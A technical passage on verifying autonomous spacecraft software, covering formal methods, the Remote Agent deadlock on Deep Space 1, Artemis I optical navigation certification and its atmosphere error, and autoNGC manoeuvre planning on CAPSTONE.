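NASA's Remote Agent, an experimental program that commanded the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, went through a similar sequence. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the team found 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months, mostly on fast, simple testbeds. On the most realistic testbeds, the team ran only the planned scenarios and some performance and timing tests, so it could miss faults that depend on both an unusual event and the exact timing of the real computer.

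### Checking every case

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, define formal verification as a mathematical analysis of all of a system's behaviours. It starts with a precisely stated property. On Artemis I, for example, OpNav was to take over automatically if communication failed after its certification. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this becomes

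□((certified ∧ contact lost) → ◇ OpNav in charge).

The square means "always", the diamond "eventually", ∧ "and", and the arrow "implies". Writing the requirement out reveals a weakness, because a system that switched to OpNav after splashdown would satisfy it. An engineer would want to replace "eventually" with a deadline such as "within 60 seconds".

**Model checking** suits properties like this one. An engineer describes the software as a finite set of states and the steps between them. A program then explores every state the software can reach and, if it finds a sequence that breaks the property, prints the steps. The method is particularly good for tasks that run at the same time. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a tester has little control over which one happens. The main difficulty is the number of states, which grows so fast that engineers usually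 have to simplify the software first.

**Theorem proving** can handle quantities with infinitely many possible values, such as distances. Take a filter that estimates one number. If P is the square of its sigma and R the square of the measurement's sigma, the new value of P after an update is

P − P²/(P + R) = P × R/(P + R).

Both P and R are positive, so R/(P + R) is less than one and the filter's uncertainty always falls. Engineers can write this argument in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks each step. The proof covers every pair of positive values, which no test could do. But the formula doesn't include the measurement, so the filter's uncertainty falls even when the picture is faulty.

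**Run-time monitors** check a property while the vehicle operates, which is useful when the whole system is too complicated to prove anything about. A monitor could sound an alarm if OpNav had not taken over 60 seconds after contact ended. It could never report a breach of the version with "eventually", because OpNav could still take over later. According to a talk summary in AR4Space's *Invited Speakers*, NASA's FRET tool helps engineers write such requirements in structured English, converts them into formal ones and exposes inconsistencies. The *Schedule* (2026) for NFM 2026, a symposium on formal methods, lists work by Aurandt and colleagues that turns FRET requirements into monitors for computers with limited resources.

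### The deadlock aboard Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent had three parts: a planner, a program that diagnosed faults, and the Executive, which carried out the plans. The Executive ran many tasks at once, and they could conflict, for instance if one turned a camera on while another turned it off. Each task therefore had to reserve what it needed in a lock table. A background task called the daemon compared the table with the actual state of the spacecraft and took action if that state had changed unexpectedly.

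In April and May 1997, two years before the flight experiment, Havelund and colleagues checked part of the Executive with a model checker called SPIN. They reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model of the operations on the lock table. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took another week. They tested two properties. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if something a task relied on broke, the task had to stop. The second property had the form

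□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed).

The team found five errors. One only wasted time, and the other four came from tasks interleaving in unexpected ways. In one of these four, the daemon checked for new events, found none and decided to sleep. If an event occurred before the daemon was actually asleep, the wake-up signal had no effect, and the daemon slept without responding to the problem it was meant to catch. The team proposed making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt. The Executive's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors.

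The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. SpaceDaily reported that the next morning it failed to shut down the ion engine as expected. Two tasks in the Executive had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had missed the signal it needed because the signal arrived just as the task was about to start waiting, the same mistake as in the daemon.

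The spacecraft was otherwise healthy, and controllers halted the experiment from the ground. The team found the cause by late afternoon, and a six-hour run on Friday completed the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives. The engineers had written a correction but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

SPIN could not have caught this error because nobody had applied it to the faulty code. The 1997 model covered the lock table, but the deadlock was in another part of the Executive, which programmers wrote after the model checking ended. The model checking was a trial of the technique and was not used to approve the software for flight. Searching the new code for the known mistake would have taken much less work than a second full analysis.

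After the failure, Havelund's group tried to find the error without being told where it was. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the other built a small model from them. They reproduced the deadlock within two days of receiving the code. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, so an unfamiliar error might have taken much longer.

Nicola Muscettola, one of the Remote Agent's scientists, told McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without the bug appearing. If those runs had been independent samples of flight conditions, they would have supported a reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. A system that reliable would fail on its first flight at most one time in a thousand. It is more likely that the test computers rarely or never reproduced the timing aboard the spacecraft. Havelund and colleagues note that the scheduling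 of tasks depends heavily on the computer's operating environment.

### Proofs from 2025 and 2026

Some aircraft companies now routinely use proof. *Software is infrastructure (2025)* reports that Airbus replaced traditional unit tests of safety-critical code with proofs, starting with programs for the A380, A400M and A350. Dassault estimated that proof saved it about a person-month on each release of its flight software.

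Recent research has produced proofs about several functions close to navigation. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) covers monitors that NASA flew on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) had language models propose settings for spacecraft controllers and accepted only those that passed a mathematical check. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2026) deals with how a humanoid robot works out which way is up, a problem similar to estimating the attitude of a spacecraft or aircraft.

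| Function | Property proved | Main assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone monitors | The C code raises the same alarms as the formal specification | The compiler and the tools' models of both languages are correct | 1,854 lines in the verifier |
| Docking control | The spacecraft always obeys a speed limit, and it docks within a set number of steps and stays docked | Simplified orbital motion in one-second steps, with unlimited thrust in the basic version | 8 numbers in the control law |
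| Tilt estimation | The estimate settles on one of two fixed values | Sensors that follow ideal equations | 9,997 lines of definitions and proof |

None of these proofs covers a complete navigation system. The docking problem begins only about 1.2 metres from the target, and the controller receives the position instead of estimating it. With the two best language models, the typical proof guaranteed docking within about 38 seconds. In a related problem, chasing a manoeuvring target, the ranking of the best designs changed when Jain and colleagues calculated the motion by a slightly different method. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program (2025)* describes how other researchers proved similar docking properties for a small neural network.

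The tilt result is limited because only one of the two fixed values is the true tilt, while the other is exactly upside down. The method's inventors had also proved by hand that almost every starting point leads to the true tilt, but Affeldt and colleagues have not yet checked that part by computer.

The drone monitors are the closest to everyday engineering. An engineer writes a short specification, and a program called Copilot translates it into C. Scott and colleagues built a second program that proves, for each monitor, that the C code matches the specification. It exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one where the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of the specified 0. For decimal arithmetic, the proof mostly shows only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, not that the result is accurate after rounding. For the drone flights, the team added randomised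 tests for crashes, running time and memory use.

Other studies use bounded model checking, which examines every behaviour up to a fixed number of steps. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance (2025)* applied it to a drone's collision avoidance code. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models (2025)* applied it to nine aerospace control components, including a drone guidance algorithm, and used language models to turn the written requirements into properties to check. This saves work, but if the language model mistranslates a requirement, the checker may prove the wrong property, so a person still has to compare each property with its requirement.

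### What a proof leaves open about the sensors

One of Scott and colleagues' examples warns a drone when another aircraft comes too close. If **s** is the other aircraft's position relative to the drone and **v** is its relative velocity, the time to the closest approach is

t = −(**s** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**).

Ignoring altitude, the monitor raises an alarm if two aircraft are too close or soon will be. Suppose the limits are 1,000 metres and 35 seconds. Another aircraft is 3,000 metres ahead and 500 metres to one side, approaching at 100 metres per second. It will be closest in 30 seconds, at a distance of 500 metres, so the monitor should raise an alarm. If a navigation error makes the aircraft appear 1,500 metres to the side, the monitor does not raise one. The code still meets its specification, and the proof remains valid.

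*The Prover Is the Judge (2026)* makes the same distinction for SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. Engineers can prove that a SPARK program never reads data it hasn't set or overflows, and that it computes what its specification describes, but these proofs don't show that the specification is right. Affeldt and colleagues likewise list sensor calibration as a separate condition for a correct tilt estimate.

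Engineers can at least write the assumption about the sensor into the theorem. For some of their docking designs, Jain and colleagues proved that the controller still works if measurement errors stay below a stated bound. Designers can also divide a large system into parts, each with guarantees that hold if its neighbours' guarantees hold. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) describes how NASA built such "assume-guarantee" contracts into the control software of Gateway, its planned space station near the Moon, and intended to use them in verification.

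A contract for OpNav might guarantee a range bias of less than 200 kilometres at 252,000 kilometres from the Earth if the bright edge of the atmosphere is within 5 kilometres of the stored height. Mathematicians could prove this from the geometry. On Artemis I the condition was false, so the guarantee would not have applied. Engineers learned that the condition was false only when they could compare ranges from the camera's images of the real Earth with ground tracking.

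## Validation in flight, one leg at a time

Before Artemis I, engineers had almost no pictures of the Earth taken from deep space with the camera's exact position known. Holt and colleagues supplemented their synthetic pictures with ground-based photographs of the Moon and a few images of the Earth from the OSIRIS-REx and Rosetta probes. In 2018, NASA engineers also reported that they had no good, usable model of how the atmosphere would look to the camera, and more testing on the ground would not have filled either gap.

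Artemis I could fill those gaps at little risk because the capsule carried no crew and ground tracking supplied a separate position estimate to compare with the camera's.

### Why certification came on the way out

Orion launched on 16 November 2022 and flew past the Moon five days later. NASA scheduled the certification passes between launch and the flyby. A backup for lost communication has to be ready before contact is lost, and engineers needed ground tracking to judge whether this one worked.

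The early date had a drawback because Orion's position was still well known from GPS and ground tracking, whereas a crew without contact would depend on OpNav most in the last days before re-entry. NASA therefore kept photographing the Earth and Moon for the rest of the flight.

| Pass | Target | Distance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earth | 155,000 km | Certification |
| 2 | Earth | 209,000 km | Backup certification |
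| 3 | Moon | 252,000 km | Certification |
| 4 | Moon | 224,000 km | Backup certification |
| 5–15 | Moon | 35,000–165,000 km | Gathering images |
| 16 | Earth | 379,000 km | Gathering images |
| 17–22 | Moon | 24,000–273,000 km | Gathering images |
| 23 | Earth | 293,000 km | Gathering images |
| 24 | Moon | 384,000 km | Gathering images |
| 25–26 | Earth | 151,000 km and 96,000 km | Gathering images |

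The four certification passes lasted two hours each. Engineers monitored them using diagnostic data, because Orion did not send the pictures down in real time. They had set the threshold for certification before launch, though Inman does not give its value.

The other 22 passes lasted only 10 minutes according to Inman and colleagues, or 15 according to Holt and colleagues. In a real loss of contact, each would have lasted two hours. A two-hour pass yields about 240 pictures, compared with about 20 for a 10-minute pass, so an Orion returning without ground contact would have had far more data from each pass than the analysts later had.

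### Calibration in space

Orion photographed stars 30 times to calibrate the camera, and 29 of the calibrations succeeded. In the failed one, a cluster of bright pixels appeared beside a star in one picture and was gone in the next. Inman and colleagues concluded that radiation had probably struck the detector. The software treated the cluster as a star and rejected the whole calibration because the cluster did not match the catalogue position.

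This was the safe response, but it discarded a set of otherwise good pictures. Samaan, Lovelace and colleagues describe a remedy in *Optical Navigation Attitude Estimation and Calibration Performance Improvement using Outlier Rejection*. After a first calibration, the software compares each star's measured position with its predicted one, drops any star for which the two differ by more than a set amount, and calibrates again. They tested it on synthetic pictures with a false object overlapping a star or close beside it. The old software failed in both cases, and the new version completed the calibration. NASA has since changed the software for later missions to reject such outliers.

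The calibration changed noticeably between the ground and the first measurement in space, but then stayed nearly constant. The largest later shift in the camera's alignment was less than 20 arcseconds, equivalent to about 25 kilometres sideways at a distance of 252,000 kilometres. It occurred when sunlight fell directly on the bench that holds the camera and star trackers. Inman and colleagues therefore think future flights need a calibration on the ground and one in orbit, but not one before every pass. Their repeated measurements throughout the flight are good evidence for this.

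The star trackers had more problems. At first, debris from the separation of the rocket's upper stage interfered with them. They then kept losing track of the stars without warning, which engineers traced to two thrusters whose sunlit exhaust dazzled them. Sullivan and D'Souza report that the trackers stopped sending measurements during these interruptions but sent no bad ones. OpNav relied on the same trackers for its attitude.

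### The Moon results

Engineers measured OpNav's errors by comparing its results with Orion's best estimated trajectory, which depended on ground tracking. They also estimated that trajectory's uncertainty, which was about 7 kilometres in distance for the main Moon pass. This is negligible compared with the errors in the camera's ranges.

OpNav measured the Moon's radius as 0.265 pixels too small on average in that pass. At 252,000 kilometres, this makes the Moon seem about 1,300 kilometres too far away. The error was still within the pre-flight models. The formula that Holt and colleagues published in 2018 gives a sigma of about 0.13 pixels at that distance, so the 3-sigma limit is 0.4 pixels, or 2,000 kilometres. The values used for the flight differed slightly. Agreement with the models means that engineers had correctly predicted how inaccurate a single range would be, which the navigation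 filter needs as an input, not that the range itself was accurate.

Each Moon pass had its own steady bias, and Inman and colleagues attribute the differences to the terrain on the visible edge. OpNav carries no map of that terrain, so they set the expected bias to zero and enlarged the random error to cover it. But terrain probably does not explain the whole error in the main pass, because the offset of 0.265 pixels corresponds to about 9 kilometres at the Moon's surface and the terrain was expected to vary by only 2 kilometres. In the 2018 synthetic pictures, the software also measured both the Earth and the Moon as at least a quarter of a pixel too small, so part of the bias may come from how it finds the edge.

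The results for direction are harder to interpret because the reference attitude was uncertain by 36 arcseconds, or about 1.3 pixels. In the main Moon pass, the measured centre was off by an average of 0.7 pixels along the line of the sunlight, or about 24 kilometres, and most or all of that difference could have come from the reference. In the backup pass, some of the centres were outside the predicted limits, but Inman and colleagues judged them acceptable after allowing for the uncertain reference. That is reasonable, but it means the test could not have detected a sideways error of 20 or 30 kilometres in OpNav.

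### The atmosphere error

OpNav's first pass in space imaged the Earth, starting with an exposure of 200 microseconds. Bright clouds and the Antarctic ice sheet saturated the pictures, so the automatic control shortened the exposure to the camera's minimum and then alternated between 1 and 50 microseconds. This switching alone changed the measured radius of the Earth by nearly half a pixel.

The measured radius was also outside the 3-sigma limits. Error in the best estimated trajectory could not explain this, because the distance error of about 5.5 kilometres corresponded to only 0.01 pixels. The backup pass had the same problem.

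After the flight, engineers used a well-exposed picture taken from about 149,000 kilometres to calculate where Earth's edge would have appeared without an atmosphere. The software had detected the edge 1.18 pixels farther out, about 24 kilometres above the surface. The average for all the pictures in the two certification passes was about 25 kilometres, compared with the 35 that OpNav had assumed.

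The camera measures the angle between the Earth's centre and its visible edge, and the software supplies the radius, so an error in the radius changes the distance in the same proportion. With a surface radius of 6,371 kilometres, the true edge was at 6,396 kilometres and the assumed edge at 6,406. The software therefore multiplied the true distance by 6,406/6,396:

149,000 × 6,406 / 6,396 ≈ 149,230 km.

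Orion seemed about 230 kilometres farther from the Earth than it was. The error is always about 0.16 per cent of the distance, so at the last pass before re-entry, 96,000 kilometres out, it would have been 150 kilometres.

### How much the filter corrected

Orion's navigation filter estimated that the measured radius was too small by 12.15 kilometres at the end of the first Earth certification pass and by 12.3 kilometres at the end of the second. The post-flight analysis estimated the error in the assumed atmosphere at 10 kilometres. The filter had therefore corrected for the whole error plus about 2 kilometres, and that excess was equivalent to roughly 50 kilometres of range at the distance of the first pass.

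OpNav could pass its certification even though its Earth measurements fell outside their predicted limits, because engineers applied the pass mark to the filter's position estimate, which the bias correction had largely protected.

The correction also means that a small residual doesn't show that the camera's range was right. According to Sullivan and D'Souza, residuals in the first pass started at around a million feet, or 300 kilometres, and the range residuals settled around zero within about half an hour. The camera's ranges were still wrong, but the filter had estimated the error and included it in its predictions.

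It could learn this partly because it already had a good position. Suppose, in an invented case, that the filter's distance estimate has a sigma of 10 kilometres and its estimate of the range bias has a sigma of 200. The camera's ranges are consistently 230 kilometres too long, and there are enough pictures to average out the random noise. The filter divides the discrepancy in proportion to the squares of the two sigmas, so the share that goes into the distance is

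10² / (10² + 200²) = 0.0025.

The estimated distance moves by only 0.6 kilometres, and the filter treats the rest of the discrepancy as bias. If Orion has been out of contact for days and the distance sigma has also grown to 200 kilometres, the filter attributes half the discrepancy to distance, and the estimate moves 115 kilometres in the wrong direction. A real filter would do better as it collected pictures from different distances, because a false distance eventually conflicts with the laws of motion, but it would have less time to improve near the end of the return.

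A crew that lost contact after the certification passes would benefit from the camera biases the filter had already estimated if the filter had retained them, which is uncertain. The filter uses one set of biases for both the Earth and the Moon, and these can change slowly over time. Most of the passes after the first two were of the Moon, which has no atmosphere, so they could have pulled the estimates away from the values that suited the Earth.

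Because of a software limitation, the two bodies also shared the same noise settings at every distance. Engineers chose cautious values that allowed for large errors, which may be why the filter accepted all of the more than 700 OpNav measurements it processed, including the Earth measurements that fell outside the pre-flight models.

### Would 25 kilometres be right on another flight?

Inman and colleagues reprocessed the Earth images assuming a 25-kilometre atmosphere, and the range errors fell substantially. This confirms the diagnosis but is a weak test of the 25-kilometre figure. They had calculated it from the certification images, so it was bound to reduce the average error in them. They do not give separate results for the Earth passes on the way home, which would have been a fairer test.

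The filter's bias estimates give some support to the idea that the error was a fixed height. Pass 1 was at 155,000 kilometres and pass 2 at 209,000. If the software had instead placed the edge half a pixel too far in, the radius error would have been about 10.6 kilometres in the first pass and 14.3 in the second. The filter's estimate hardly changed between them. However, the filter may have carried some of its first estimate into the second pass, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

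Exposure is a bigger worry. At a distance of 149,000 kilometres, one pixel covers about 20 kilometres, so the half-pixel change between the two exposures equals about 10 kilometres of radius, as much as the entire atmosphere error. The 25 kilometres is an average over pictures this camera took of the Earth at different exposures on two days in November 2022, and a different exposure or cloud pattern could change it.

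There is little flight data from other distances. Engineers left pass 16, the most distant view of the Earth, out of the analysis because the update from ground tracking had large known errors. They also excluded two of the short Moon passes because telemetry problems had left gaps in the data. If the three remaining Earth passes after certification lasted 10 minutes each, they contain only about 60 pictures in total, compared with about 480 in the two certification passes.

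### From the outbound leg to the return

Some of what engineers learned on the outbound leg applies directly to the return, because the camera, its computer, the star calibration and the link to the filter were the same on both legs and showed no sign of deterioration in the later passes. According to Inman, OpNav successfully processed every picture from the flight.

The lighting changed much more. Over the mission, the sunlit part of the Earth's disc ranged from about 82 per cent to 10 per cent, and the Moon's from almost 100 per cent to 27 per cent. NASA's *Artemis I* (2022) shows that the camera photographed the Earth as a thin crescent on 9 December, two days before splashdown. NASA said it wanted pictures at different phases and distances to help certify the camera under different lighting.

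A table of camera settings can quickly become useless when the geometry changes, as one did on Artemis I. Shortly before the engine burn that sent it home, Orion descended quickly towards the Moon and crossed the day-night boundary. *Camera Exposure Time Determination for Artemis I Lunar Flyby* (Kobylka, 2024) explains that engineers had to develop a new way to choose exposure times for the pictures they took there. Those pictures were for research into navigating by surface features, so the problem did not affect the certified system.

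The largest gap in the validation is that ground tracking, not OpNav, guided Orion's return to Earth. Sullivan and D'Souza write that the outbound passes certified OpNav for the return leg, but the evidence that it could deliver the capsule to a safe entry angle still came from calculations. Before the flight, Holt and colleagues had used covariance analysis, with error models that assumed an atmosphere of 35 kilometres, to show that Orion would stay within the entry corridor.

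Engineers could get closer to a direct test by replaying the return with OpNav's pictures and no updates from the ground, much as they did with Lovell's sightings after Apollo 8. The main papers on Artemis I's navigation do not report such a replay. Because the short passes provided only a twelfth of the pictures that passes in a real emergency would, the random part of each pass's average error would be about 3.5 times as large. If the replayed capsule still reached the corridor, that would be strong evidence, but if it missed, engineers would have to work out whether the short passes caused the miss.

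### Attitude from stars on Artemis II

NASA planned to expand OpNav's role with each mission. According to Prokop in 2021, it would provide range and direction on Artemis I, determine attitude from its own camera's pictures of stars on Artemis II, and help with rendezvous on Artemis III.

The attitude software finds the stars in a picture, matches their pattern to a catalogue without a first guess, and calculates which way the camera was pointing. It also has to correct for the spacecraft's motion. Orion travels round the Sun with the Earth at about 30 kilometres per second, which shifts the apparent positions of stars by up to 20 arcseconds, or 0.7 pixels.

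In 20 simulated pictures from a slowly turning spacecraft, Samaan and colleagues found an average attitude error of about 25 arcseconds, equivalent to a sideways error of 30 kilometres at a distance of 252,000 kilometres. Removing bad stars reduced the error considerably. In one simulated picture with ten identified stars, the error was 48 arcseconds with all ten, 28 after the software dropped the worst one and 23 after it dropped four.

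Artemis II carried four astronauts round the Moon between 1 and 10 April 2026 and reached about 406,800 kilometres from Earth, according to NASA's *Artemis II Mission Milestones* (2026). Melendrez, who leads the integration of Orion's imaging equipment, lists one OpNav camera and one docking camera among the optical systems for the flight. Before the flight, Inman wrote that OpNav would again take pictures in daily passes and become the primary source of navigation if contact was lost.

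NASA does not appear to have published any results on OpNav's accuracy from Artemis II by early December 2026, so the flight is not yet evidence that the attitude software worked or that a lower atmosphere setting improved the ranges. Outsiders may be able to use pictures from the flight to test at least the effect of the atmosphere setting. *Artemis II Lunar Science Data User Guide* (Baker, Banks and colleagues, 2026) includes the OpNav and docking cameras in its description of the mission's public archive. Anyone who knew precisely where Orion was and how the camera was pointing could check the 25-kilometre figure against pictures that were not used to produce it.

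### Rendezvous on Artemis III

The rendezvous software was originally meant to help Orion find the Gateway station. Artemis III is now an Earth-orbit test flight, added ahead of the first landing, that will carry four astronauts (NASA, 2026). Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the crew will test rendezvous and docking with commercial lunar landers, with launch planned for mid-2027.

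For rendezvous, Orion uses its docking camera instead of the OpNav camera. *Overview of Orion Docking Camera Bearing Algorithms* (Whiteaker, Reszka and colleagues, 2022) describes two programs that work together. From far away, the other spacecraft looks like a star, so ImgAtt identifies the real stars from the catalogue and leaves the remaining points of light as possible targets. Closer in, shadows, including Orion's own, can break the target into several bright patches. CAPRI groups these patches and calculates a weighted average of their positions. The resulting direction to the target, which doesn't include a distance, goes to a separate filter for relative navigation.

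CAPRI had an advantage over OpNav in ground testing because engineers already had real pictures of spacecraft in orbit. They tested it on scenes with glare, escaping gas and other large objects nearby, and it consistently found the correct target. Earlier flights also helped engineers prepare. On Artemis I, Orion pointed the OpNav camera at its discarded upper stage to collect pictures for developing the long-range search. On Artemis II, the crew steered Orion by hand near the same kind of stage, as NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* describes.

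A successful docking in low Earth orbit would be good evidence that the camera works and that its measurements enter the filter correctly. It would be weaker evidence for a docking near the Moon, where the lighting, relative motion and background will differ. In low orbit, for example, the Earth can fill much of the view. The crew would also lack GPS near the Moon.

The change of mission also means that Artemis III can add almost nothing to the evidence on OpNav's ranges. From low orbit, the Earth is far too large to fit in the camera's picture, and the Moon is so distant that a one-pixel error in its measured radius would change the range by more than 11,000 kilometres. *How NASA's Artemis III Lander Test Will Pave Way for Moon Landings* (Beckinger, 2026) gives 2028 as the planned date for the first landing. Unless NASA adds another lunar flight before then, that mission will be the next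 chance to photograph the Earth and Moon on a journey home, and its crew may need to rely on OpNav.

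## Planning manoeuvres on board

Artemis I tested whether Orion could find its position without help from Earth. A crew that has lost contact must also use that position to decide when to fire the engine, in which direction and for how long. Prokop writes that navigation data computed on board would replace the course updates that the ground normally sends. OpNav only supplies measurements, so the burn has to be planned by other software, which could still plan it badly from an accurate position.

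### From a position to a burn

On-board planning usually takes five steps.

1. The computer propagates the latest estimate of position and velocity forward to the time of the burn, using a model of gravity and other forces.
2. It reads the target condition, such as a certain angle of entry into the atmosphere. Engineers normally choose this beforehand.
3. It solves for the burn. Starting from a guess, Δv, it predicts the miss at the target, **m**, and calculates a matrix J that describes how the miss changes with each component of the burn. The next guess is Δv − J⁻¹**m**. The computer repeats this until the predicted miss is small enough.
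4. It checks the burn against the spacecraft's limits. There must be enough propellant, for instance, and turning to the firing direction must not expose a delicate instrument to the Sun.
5. It turns the spacecraft, fires the engine and stops when the accelerometers show the right change in velocity.

An error in the starting estimate passes through all five steps. For example, suppose a hypothetical spacecraft moves in a straight line without gravity and reaches its target after a time t. If its estimated position is wrong by δr and its estimated velocity by δv in the same direction, the predicted miss is wrong by δr + δv × t. The planner divides the predicted miss by t to get the velocity change that cancels it, so the burn is wrong by δr/t + δv.

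With errors of 10 kilometres and 10 centimetres per second, the results are:

| Time left | Error in the burn | Miss after a perfectly executed burn |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 seconds (28 hours) | 0.2 m/s | 20 km |
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 1.1 m/s | 11 km |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 10.1 m/s | 10.1 km |

An early burn needs little propellant to correct a position error, but the velocity error then has a long time to grow. Waiting improves accuracy but greatly increases the propellant needed to correct the same position error.

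### autoNGC at the Moon

In March 2026, NASA tested on-board planning in lunar orbit with autoNGC, a set of navigation and guidance programs from its Goddard Space Flight Center. The software ran on CAPSTONE, a microwave-sized spacecraft owned by Advanced Space. It flies a near-rectilinear halo orbit, a long loop that passes close to the Moon about every six and a half days and needs small burns to maintain. According to *Flight Test of the autonomous Navigation, Guidance, and Control (autoNGC) Software* (2026), autoNGC had already planned burns in low Earth orbit in 2025, on NASA's Starling mission, using GPS positions.

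*Navigation and Maneuver Planning Results from the autoNGC CAPSTONE Flight Test* (Pritchett, De Vries and colleagues) gives two success criteria. First, navigation had to perform within the tolerance that ground tests predicted, after allowing for differences between those tests and the flight. This criterion is fairly lenient, because missing data in flight counts as one of those differences. Second, engineers on the ground had to verify that the on-board plans would keep CAPSTONE in its orbit.

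The developers started with a MATLAB simulation of the navigation filter. They then ran the software on an ordinary computer, a flight-type processor, the DIGLET testbed and the CAPSTONE FlatSat, a bench-top version of the spacecraft's electronics. After these tests, they uploaded it to CAPSTONE.

For the test, Deep Space Network antennas on Earth measured CAPSTONE's range and Doppler, and computers at Goddard converted the data and sent it to the spacecraft in near real time. The on-board filter used the data to estimate position and velocity, and predicted the path between tracking sessions. In less than a week, the filter's 3-sigma position uncertainty fell below 10 kilometres.

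CAPSTONE's operators started a plan by sending a command with the target settings. The planner took the filter's estimate at that moment, called the data cut-off, and propagated it to a burn time the operators had chosen. It then targeted a close pass of the Moon six and a half orbits ahead, or about six weeks. The burn had to make the time of that pass and one component of the velocity match a reference orbit.

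| Plan and data cut-off | Position error | Velocity error | Planned burn | Velocity error as a share of the burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184-1, 5 March | 81.9 km | 107.4 cm/s | 84.7 cm/s | 127% |
| 184-2, 6 March | 28.9 km | 16.2 cm/s | 48.2 cm/s | 34% |
| 184-3, 8 March | 39.1 km | 15.7 cm/s | 40.0 cm/s | 39% |
| 184-4, 9 March | 24.7 km | 5.3 cm/s | 28.0 cm/s | 19% |

Advanced Space's ground process requires uncertainties of no more than 10 kilometres in position and 10 centimetres per second in velocity at the data cut-off. All four position errors exceeded the limit, and only the last velocity error was within it. The ground limits are 3-sigma values, while the table gives individual errors. This difference makes the comparison worse for autoNGC, because a system that meets a 3-sigma limit should have errors well inside it most of the time.

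In the first plan, the velocity error was larger than the burn, so much of that burn may have been correcting a drift that existed only in the estimate. Their numbering makes these look like successive plans for one burn, although Pritchett and colleagues count them as four manoeuvres. If it was one burn, its planned size fell by two-thirds in four days, largely as the estimate improved.

Besides estimation error, the on-board burns differed from the ground's because the two planners used different models of the spacecraft's motion and chose burns differently. A burn has three components and this target sets only two conditions, so many burns would satisfy it. The ground's program searches for the best of them, while autoNGC looks for one that works. Pritchett and colleagues report that on-board planning did satisfy the conditions for staying in orbit. That check is informative only if engineers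 start it from the ground's estimate, because any plan that solves the on-board planner's equations will pass when they start from the on-board estimate used to make it.

The experiment also had gaps in tracking. One came from a fault in the ground software and another from Artemis II, which needed the same antennas. During that flight, CAPSTONE's contact fell to a few sessions a week, according to NASA. Artemis II launched in April, so a gap during the flight cannot explain the errors in the March plans. Some Doppler measurements were missing, as were some records of how the ground stations had varied their transmitting frequency. Without those records, a filter cannot determine how much of a frequency shift comes from the spacecraft's motion.

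The March test demonstrated on-board computing but not independence from ground contact. The ground supplied the tracking data, the command to plan, the target, the time of the burn and the final check. Pritchett and colleagues do not report that CAPSTONE flew any of the four plans.

In April, autoNGC came closer to independence from the ground by navigating from star-tracker pictures of the Moon, the Earth and other bodies. NASA says this sometimes outperformed ground-based methods for real-time navigation on board. *autoNGC Flight OpNav Experiment Results on CAPSTONE* calls the demonstration a success, but it was separate from the March plans, none of which used the camera. *Enabling Earth Independent Navigation, Guidance and Control With the autoNGC Flight Software* says the next flight of autoNGC, on CAPSTONE-02 in 2027, will add rendezvous.

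### Deep Space 1 and the rule of half

Spacecraft had planned and flown their own burns long before this. Deep Space 1, the probe on which the Remote Agent deadlocked in 1999, also carried a navigation system called AutoNav. It photographed asteroids against the stars and worked out the probe's position from the asteroids' apparent shift. JPL's *Autonomous Navigation* describes this as the first time a spacecraft had located itself this way.

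Stray light in the camera caused early errors of up to 10,000 kilometres in position and 7 metres per second in velocity. In *Autonomous Optical Navigation (AutoNav)*, Riedel, Bhaskaran and colleagues still considered that accuracy adequate for cruising between planets. New software eventually reduced the errors to about 250 kilometres and 0.2 metres per second.

On 29 March 1999, AutoNav's planner calculated that the probe's position was too uncertain to justify a change, so it kept the existing thrust plan. Engineers then changed a setting so that it would update the plan regardless. The update on 12 April was usable, but the next one failed, partly because the changes the planner was computing were too small to be meaningful. The probe went back to the original plan.

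In June, AutoNav planned and flew its first separate course correction, a burn of 1.5 metres per second. It split the burn into two parts because the spacecraft could not safely point in the required direction. The controllers' rule was to replace any planned burn that did not at least halve the remaining miss distance, as judged against ground tracking.

A plan of 6 July failed that test. A change in how the software modelled small pushes from the thrusters had shifted its solution by about 400 kilometres, well within the filter's stated uncertainty. The filter was working as designed, but the burn was not worth making, and controllers cancelled it. On 22 July another plan barely passed, but a software fault had disrupted the image processing, so controllers switched to a burn already loaded from the ground.

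Later that month, AutoNav failed to track the asteroid Braille in the last half-hour before the flyby. Braille was much dimmer than expected, and the software briefly locked on to a false signal, probably from a cosmic ray. That autumn, though, the probe navigated itself for five weeks without corrections from the ground.

### Deep Impact's first burn

On 4 July 2005, NASA deliberately crashed a probe from its Deep Impact mission into the comet Tempel 1. Ground navigators aimed the probe until its release 24 hours before impact, and a version of AutoNav steered it for the last two hours. A stored sequence set the times for pictures and burns, and AutoNav chose the size and direction of each burn. *Autonomous Navigation for the Deep Impact Mission Encounter with Comet Tempel 1*, by Mastrodemos, Kubitschek and Synnott, calls this "scripted autonomy".

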